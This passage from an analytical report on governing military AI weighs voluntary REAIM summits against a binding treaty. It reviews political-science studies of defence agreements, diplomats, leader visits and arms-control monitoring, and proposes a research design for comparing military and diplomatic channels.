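The same directive makes the American conduct of September 2026 look odd. According to Xinhua's summary, it contains several provisions similar to those American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva. But in June Donald Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, and by late September the government had not published a new version. American diplomats may well have been avoiding an international promise to keep safeguards that the Pentagon was about to drop. If the new directive keeps them, a better explanation would be that Washington accepts the safeguards as its own policy but does not want other states to hold it to them.

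An effective international norm would have made that revision harder. The United States had endorsed two REAIM texts and written the Political Declaration, but this does not seem to have delayed the order. Comparing the old and new directives, once both are public, will be a fairly good test of whether the endorsements restrained anything.

### Do the summits get in the way of a treaty?

People who favour the defence-led forums argue that a weak norm officers can use is better than a strong one that is never agreed. This argument has some merit. The CCW's delegates spent a night in November negotiating the verb in their mandate, while the A Coruña text sets out what a procurement officer should ask for in a test plan. Defence ministries write test plans, train crews and keep records, so involving them early makes it more likely that someone will carry out the advice.

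Treaty supporters can reply that such texts do harm by helping governments avoid binding law. A government under pressure to negotiate can point to the voluntary principles and say that it is already dealing with the matter. At the review conference, the United States argued for voluntary norms over immediate prohibitions. Treaty supporters can add that each summit takes up the time of the few officials who understand the subject, which matters most for poorer states.

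Washington had, however, declined to endorse a set of voluntary norms in A Coruña nine months earlier. It would presumably have signed if it were using the summits as a substitute for a treaty. Russia, the most stubborn opponent of negotiations, has never endorsed a REAIM text, so the summits cannot have given it an excuse to oppose them.

The lists of endorsing states are further evidence against the claim that the REAIM summits displaced work on a treaty. Four of the seven states that proposed negotiations in October 2026 (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) had endorsed the A Coruña text. So had France, Germany and Italy, which joined a wider call for a strict negotiating mandate. Support for a treaty grew during the same years in which the summits met. The United Kingdom fits the critics' argument better, because it endorsed the A Coruña text but did not join the wider call. However,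 it had doubted the need for new law for years before the first summit, so its position can be explained without REAIM.

Displacement could become a more serious problem in the next two years. Løvold argues that states which want binding rules must now look outside the CCW, as they did for mines and cluster munitions. Many European governments would then have to choose between a treaty without the United States and a voluntary text that Washington might one day rejoin. Their defence ministries would strongly prefer the voluntary text because they have to operate alongside American forces. The expert group has until 2028 to produce its instrument, and any one of the 128 parties could still block it from becoming binding.

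## Studies of many countries: contacts, rank and agreement

The 1972 naval agreement, the Ladakh talks and the Geneva meeting on AI differed in so many ways that nobody can isolate the effect of the channel. Political scientists have tried to get around this by collecting data on thousands of agreements, visits and diplomatic postings. Much of the data comes from the United States, and most of it concerns routine business. No published study appears to isolate the effect of military channels on AI agreements, but the existing work makes some explanations of the cases more plausible than others.

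### Defence agreements and contacts

A defence cooperation agreement is a bilateral framework for everyday work such as joint exercises, arms sales, research and the exchange of classified information. Unlike an alliance, it does not commit either side to fight for the other. Kinne (2018), in *Defense Cooperation Agreements and the Emergence of a Global Security Network*, put the number in force at nearly a thousand. Pham and Xiong (2025), in *Network Spillover*, cite his later work for a figure of just over 600 signed by the mid-2010s, so the count seems to depend on the definition.

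Kinne (2025) studied why some of these agreements lead to more cooperation than others. In the interview *Five Questions on Defense Cooperation Agreements*, he explains that he counted how many third countries each pair of states both had defence agreements with, and compared this with how much the pair cooperated, for example in peacekeeping and the arms trade. Pairs with more shared partners cooperated more, though he gives no figure for the size of the effect in the interview. The proposed explanation is practical compatibility. For example, two air forces can refuel each other's aircraft only if they use the same one of the two available systems, and countries that have both adapted to American equipment have already settled which one to use.

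The main weakness is that countries with many partners in common tend to be on the same side anyway. Japan and Australia are both American allies and might train together regardless of their other agreements. Trade is another possible common cause, and Pham and Xiong study it as a source of defence agreements. The outcome is also a poor measure for rivals. The United States and China do not want compatible tankers, and they would judge a military channel by whether dangerous encounters became rarer.

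Kinne says his argument applies wherever countries have to coordinate their policies, and that he found the same pattern in trade and investment. Kinne and Peinhardt examine whether defence agreements and investment treaties encourage each other, and argue that earlier research paid too little attention to third countries. For AI, this suggests a modest role for a country that works with both armed forces and uses the same testing terms with each. It does not suggest that such contacts would make either side accept a limit on its weapons.

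Data on the Chinese military give more reason for caution. The US National Defense University keeps a database of the PLA's senior meetings, exercises and port calls since 2002. In *China's Military Diplomacy*, Saunders and Ha (2025) find that contacts fall or stop when relations are strained and tend to rise when they are good, so any simple comparison of contact with conflict is subject to the selection problem. They also write that PLA contacts often put form over substance and do not necessarily build much trust.

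Saunders and Shyy (2019), in *China's Military Diplomacy*, left dialogues, functional exchanges and military education out of their statistics because the public record was too patchy. The database therefore omits the contacts most relevant here, such as the MMCA talks, in which officers discuss how close two aircraft came. It provides much more information about meetings between ministers.

### Who signs agreements

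*Diplomatic Capacity and International Cooperation* (Malis and Thrall, 2025) uses more than 5,000 bilateral agreements that the United States concluded between 1989 and 2016 without a Senate vote. These agreements are binding under international law. Defence is the largest category, with 1,635 agreements, but most of those cover matters such as buying equipment, exchanging information and the legal status of visiting troops. Nonproliferation is a separate category, with 273 agreements.

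Malis and Thrall also identified who signed 1,393 of the agreements for the United States. The State Department column includes embassy staff.

| Subject | Agreements examined | Signed by embassy staff | Signed by any State Department official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 308 | 46% | 50% |
| Science, space and technology | 195 | 28% | 47% |
| Nonproliferation | 27 | 67% | 89% |
| All subjects | 1,393 | 48% | 63% |

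So diplomats signed half of the defence agreements, and nearly all of the few on nonproliferation, the subject nearest to arms control. Signatures don't always show who negotiated an agreement. An ambassador may sign a text that colonels wrote, although Malis and Thrall think senior officials more often sign what junior diplomats have negotiated. They could also examine only agreements with full text online. Even so, the figures make it hard to assume that a defence agreement was made by soldiers.

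They mainly asked when officials have influence of their own. An embassy with more staff could be in a more important country, so they examined whether the advantage of a large embassy grew when the president was busy running for re-election. They compared 165 countries in half-year periods, four of which covered the last six months of a re-election year.

The advantage did grow during those periods. The effect of having about seven more officers at an embassy was larger by 0.17 to 0.20 agreements per country, against an average of 0.52 in a typical half-year. Officers' experience in the region and in the foreign service had smaller effects of the same kind, while time in their current post had no clear effect. An attaché, an official from another agency posted to the embassy, raised the chance of an agreement in that agency's field by a further 1 to 1.3 percentage points during re-election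 periods, when the average was about 4.5 per cent. That is a sizeable difference, but the estimate pools nine fields, from farming to defence, and does not isolate the effect of military attachés.

This result rests on only four re-elections, and it is unclear how far it applies outside the United States. It does fit earlier work by David Lindsey and William Hobbs. Their *Presidential Effort And International Outcomes* (2015) argues that a president's time limits what diplomacy can achieve, so results get worse when a campaign takes up more of it. Together the two studies suggest that officials matter most on subjects their leaders are not watching. Both presidents have announced the AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing themselves, so it is not one of those subjects. A working group on radio procedures might be, at least on the American side. Junior Chinese officials have shown little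 sign of using any freedom they have.

### Who is believed

In an earlier paper, *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, Malis (2021) studied the effect of diplomats on conflict. Governments replace ambassadors for political reasons, so simply comparing countries with and without an ambassador would be misleading. Malis instead relied on the State Department's practice of rotating ambassadors every three years. An ambassador who arrived in 2001 is likely to leave in 2004 whether or not relations are bad that year, so he used arrivals three years earlier to predict departures. His data cover all countries from 1960 to 2014. When an ambassador left, American exports to the country fell and the risk of a new militarised dispute with the United States rose. The effect came mainly from the departure of career diplomats.

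This is some of the best evidence that the people in a channel affect conflict, because the timing of the departures is largely accidental. But it compares an embassy working normally with the same embassy during a handover, so it cannot show whether a general would have done better or worse than the ambassador. Malis thinks ambassadors help because they care more than anyone else in their government about good relations with one country. Most officers in a military channel, by contrast, have other jobs.

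A different explanation is based on credibility. A government has reasons to bluff, so its rival discounts what it says. Lindsey (2023) argues in *Delegated Diplomacy* that a diplomat can often be believed when his government is not. The best envoy has preferences between those of the two countries. If he warns his hosts that his government will not back down, they know he would rather avoid the quarrel and so has less reason to exaggerate. Lindsey draws on more than 1,300 biographies of diplomats from declassified intelligence records, and on case studies of the American ambassadors in London and Berlin around the First World War. The theory is hard to test because historians have to judge an envoy's sympathies from the record. Not all practitioners have been convinced, and a reviewer in The Foreign Service Journal (2023) complained that the book provides almost no useful information about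 how diplomats function.

If Lindsey is right, soldiers are at a disadvantage from the start because their job includes preparing to fight the people across the table. Naval officers partly avoided this problem in the 1970s and 1980s because both sides wanted to prevent collisions, which gave them a reason to be honest about that subject, if not about others. Americans would be more likely to believe a PLA officer who seemed sympathetic to the United States, but Beijing is unlikely to send one because such an officer would be in more trouble at home.

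Officials from one government do not always say the same things. Baturo and Gray argue in *Delegating Diplomacy* that permanent delegates to the United Nations have different career incentives from the political figures who also speak there for their country. They study speeches, so their findings are more relevant to tone than to what a government will agree to.

### Does seniority help?

The largest body of evidence on senior visitors concerns presidents. Malis and Smith (2020), in *State Visits and Leader Survival*, matched American presidential visits from 1960 to 2013 with the careers of 1,156 foreign leaders. They estimated that leaders who met the president, in their own country or in the United States, were 51 to 70 per cent less likely to lose office in a given year, after allowing for economic growth, unrest, elections, aid and other influences.

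Malis and Smith argue that a president would not spend time on someone about to fall, so potential challengers can infer from a visit that the leader is secure. Part of the correlation is therefore selection, since American intelligence may know that a leader is safe and the president may visit for that reason. Malis and Smith accept this as half of their theory. They also find some support for the other half, the effect on challengers. Visits tended to be associated with a greater reduction in risk where there had recently been protests, strikes or purges, although the strength of this result varies between their tests.

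The policy gains from visits were much smaller. In the year after a US president visited, host governments voted slightly closer to the United States at the UN and imported about 6 per cent more American goods. *Quid Pro Quo Diplomacy* (2024) models mathematically how leaders make concessions to be seen with a powerful guest. On this account, a government might accept a sentence about AI mainly because it wants the summit to go well, and its agreement would give no assurance that anyone will act on the sentence afterwards.

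Roseanne McManus's *Making It Personal* (2018) finds that leaders' visits also helped deter attacks on the countries they visited between 1950 and 2007, particularly when the visitor made supportive statements and the two countries had a defence pact. That finding is about reassuring a friendly country in view of its enemies. Research by Marcus Holmes and Keren Yarhi-Milo is more relevant to talks between the enemies themselves. Malis and Smith cite it for the claim that empathy between leaders who meet in person can help produce peace agreements. Sailors who have stood the same kind of watch may have a similar advantage, but research on leaders making peace is only indirect evidence for that.

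All these comparisons are between a leader's visit and no visit, so they cannot show whether a three-star officer gets more than a colonel. The National Defense University data come closer, because they record which senior PLA officer held each meeting. Saunders and King (2026), in *From Pandemic to Purges*, find that China's defence minister held 68 per cent of senior meetings between 2018 and 2025, and the vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission another 18 per cent. A deputy chief of the Joint Staff Department used to hold many more of these meetings, but foreign armed forces have been sending more senior people, and protocol then requires a more senior Chinese host. The rise in rank therefore need not reflect what the two sides want to settle.

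The data do not record what each meeting achieved, so nobody can yet use them to test whether rank improves results. INSS's *Visualizing China's Military Diplomacy* reports 114 senior visits between the PLA and the United States, more than with any other country, yet the PLA still would not discuss AI with the United States. However, China may have met American officers so often because the danger of a clash was greatest with the United States.

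A second dataset may allow better tests. *Diplomats in Camouflage* (2026) covers China's public military meetings individually from 2000 to 2023, and notes that research on face-to-face diplomacy has concentrated on civilians. The dataset omits any meeting that both sides kept quiet, which could include some of the most important.

### Monitoring and secrecy

Rivals seldom agree to limit weapons even though both would save money by doing so. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) explains this with a trade-off. An agreement needs enough monitoring to show that each side is complying, but monitoring also shows an enemy where to strike. If detecting cheating requires more monitoring than a state can safely allow, the two sides cannot reach an agreement.

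In a simple model, a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught, and inspectors catch cheating with probability p. Complying is at least as good as cheating if p is at least G/(G + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, p must be at least one in four. Satellites can meet that threshold for missile silos without revealing much that the other side could use. For software in a drone, an external inspection gives a p close to zero. Reading the code might give a p close to one, but it would also show inspectors how to defeat the drone, and the owner will refuse if that harm exceeds the benefit of the agreement.

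Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War rivalry. These three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. The theory's main weakness is that the harm from inspection is difficult to measure in advance, so one can explain any failed talks afterwards by saying the harm must have been too great.

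The trade-off does make sense of what the earlier agreements left out, such as submarine encounters in 1972 and the number of warheads per missile in SALT I. In both cases, what the two sides could safely observe predicts the agreement's content better than the negotiators' rank does.

AI looks like an especially hard case because the same chips and programs run in warships, payroll offices and hospitals, so an inspector would see far more than the agreement covers. An article in War on the Rocks that applies the theory to AI notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. It argues that a country hoping for a lasting monopoly on advanced AI may have no comparable reason to stop.

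Rivals need not wait for better relations to do any of this. Another article in War on the Rocks, which covers more than the American and Russian agreements, concludes that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreement possible. Gorbachev's first years in power fit this pattern well, and the Lima statement fits it to some extent because it came between an American election and an inauguration. But leaders change so often that many agreements will fall near a transition by chance.

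Under this theory, military channels have a limited role. An officer cannot remove the trade-off, but one who knows exactly what an inspector would learn may be able to suggest a check that reveals less. Notification and incident reviews avoid most of the problem because a government shares some information about its forces without opening them to inspection. This is a reason to expect more confidence-building than arms control on military AI, whichever ministry conducts the talks.

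### How to test the effect of the channel

There are too few agreements on military AI for a statistical study, and most of those that exist are weak. A researcher would have to include other subjects with similar problems, such as drones, cyber operations and satellites. The unit of analysis should be one proposal, between one pair of rival states, in one half-year. An example would be advance notice of drone swarm exercises between India and China in the first half of 2027. For each proposal, the researcher would record the channel, the rank of both delegations, what their instructions let them accept, and the result on the scale from contact to binding agreement. The researcher would check separately, a year or two later, whether behaviour had changed.

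The data have to include failed proposals. For example, the Pentagon's two requests to discuss AI with the PLA would count as two failures for the military channel. A list of signed agreements would omit such proposals and make every channel look successful.

The central comparison would be between proposals that the same two countries handled in the same half-year, some through officers and some through diplomats. The leaders and the state of relations would then be the same for both groups and could not explain a difference in results. Malis and Thrall did something similar when they compared fields with and without an attaché in the same country and period. Several other differences would remain:

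- Governments tend to give officers technical subjects, on which agreement is easier. Outside experts could grade the difficulty of each proposal without knowing what became of it.
- Leaders may care about one proposal and ignore another. Their speeches and the preparations for summits give a rough measure.
- Conduct that both sides can see is easier to regulate, so the researcher should compare like with like on this point.
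- The real bargain may happen elsewhere, as it did between Kissinger and Dobrynin. Only archives or interviews can correct a record that credits the wrong channel.

The study would also have to be large. Suppose that 4.5 per cent of proposals through diplomats succeed in a half-year, the average rate in Malis and Thrall's data, and that the military channel doubles this rate. An 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual standard of statistical significance, would require about 480 observations for each channel. Observing twenty pairs of rivals on five subjects every half-year for five years would provide 1,000 in total. In practice that would be too few because results within a pair are related, and detecting a smaller effect would require many more.

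The recent purges in China's military offer a rough natural experiment on rank. The PLA's senior meetings fell from 86 in 2024 to 53 in 2025, and Saunders and King say the purges almost certainly caused the drop. One vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, Zhang Youxia, had managed relations with Russia and Pakistan, and another, He Weidong, had twice travelled to Cambodia while China was negotiating access to a naval base there. Russia, Pakistan and Cambodia each lost a senior counterpart for reasons that probably had little to do with them. If their military agreements with China stalled while their diplomatic ones continued, that would be evidence that senior officers matter. But this is a sample of only three countries, all friendly to China. Beijing also let Zhang go to Moscow in November 2025, presumably because the relationship was too important to leave to someone junior,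 and such exceptions would hide part of the effect.

An experiment could separate the effects of rank and mandate much more clearly than the studies above, none of which is a survey experiment or wargame that varies them. Researchers could give former officials and officers from two countries the same draft on reporting AI incidents. They would create eight versions by randomly varying whether the draft came from an officer or a diplomat, whether that person was senior or junior, and whether they had a mandate to settle the text. Participants would say whether they believed the offer, whether they would recommend accepting it, and what they would ask for in return. They would risk nothing by agreeing, so their answers would overstate how easily governments reach a deal. But if mandate changed the answers and rank did not, governments would have a good reason to put less effort into matching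 ranks and more into writing instructions.
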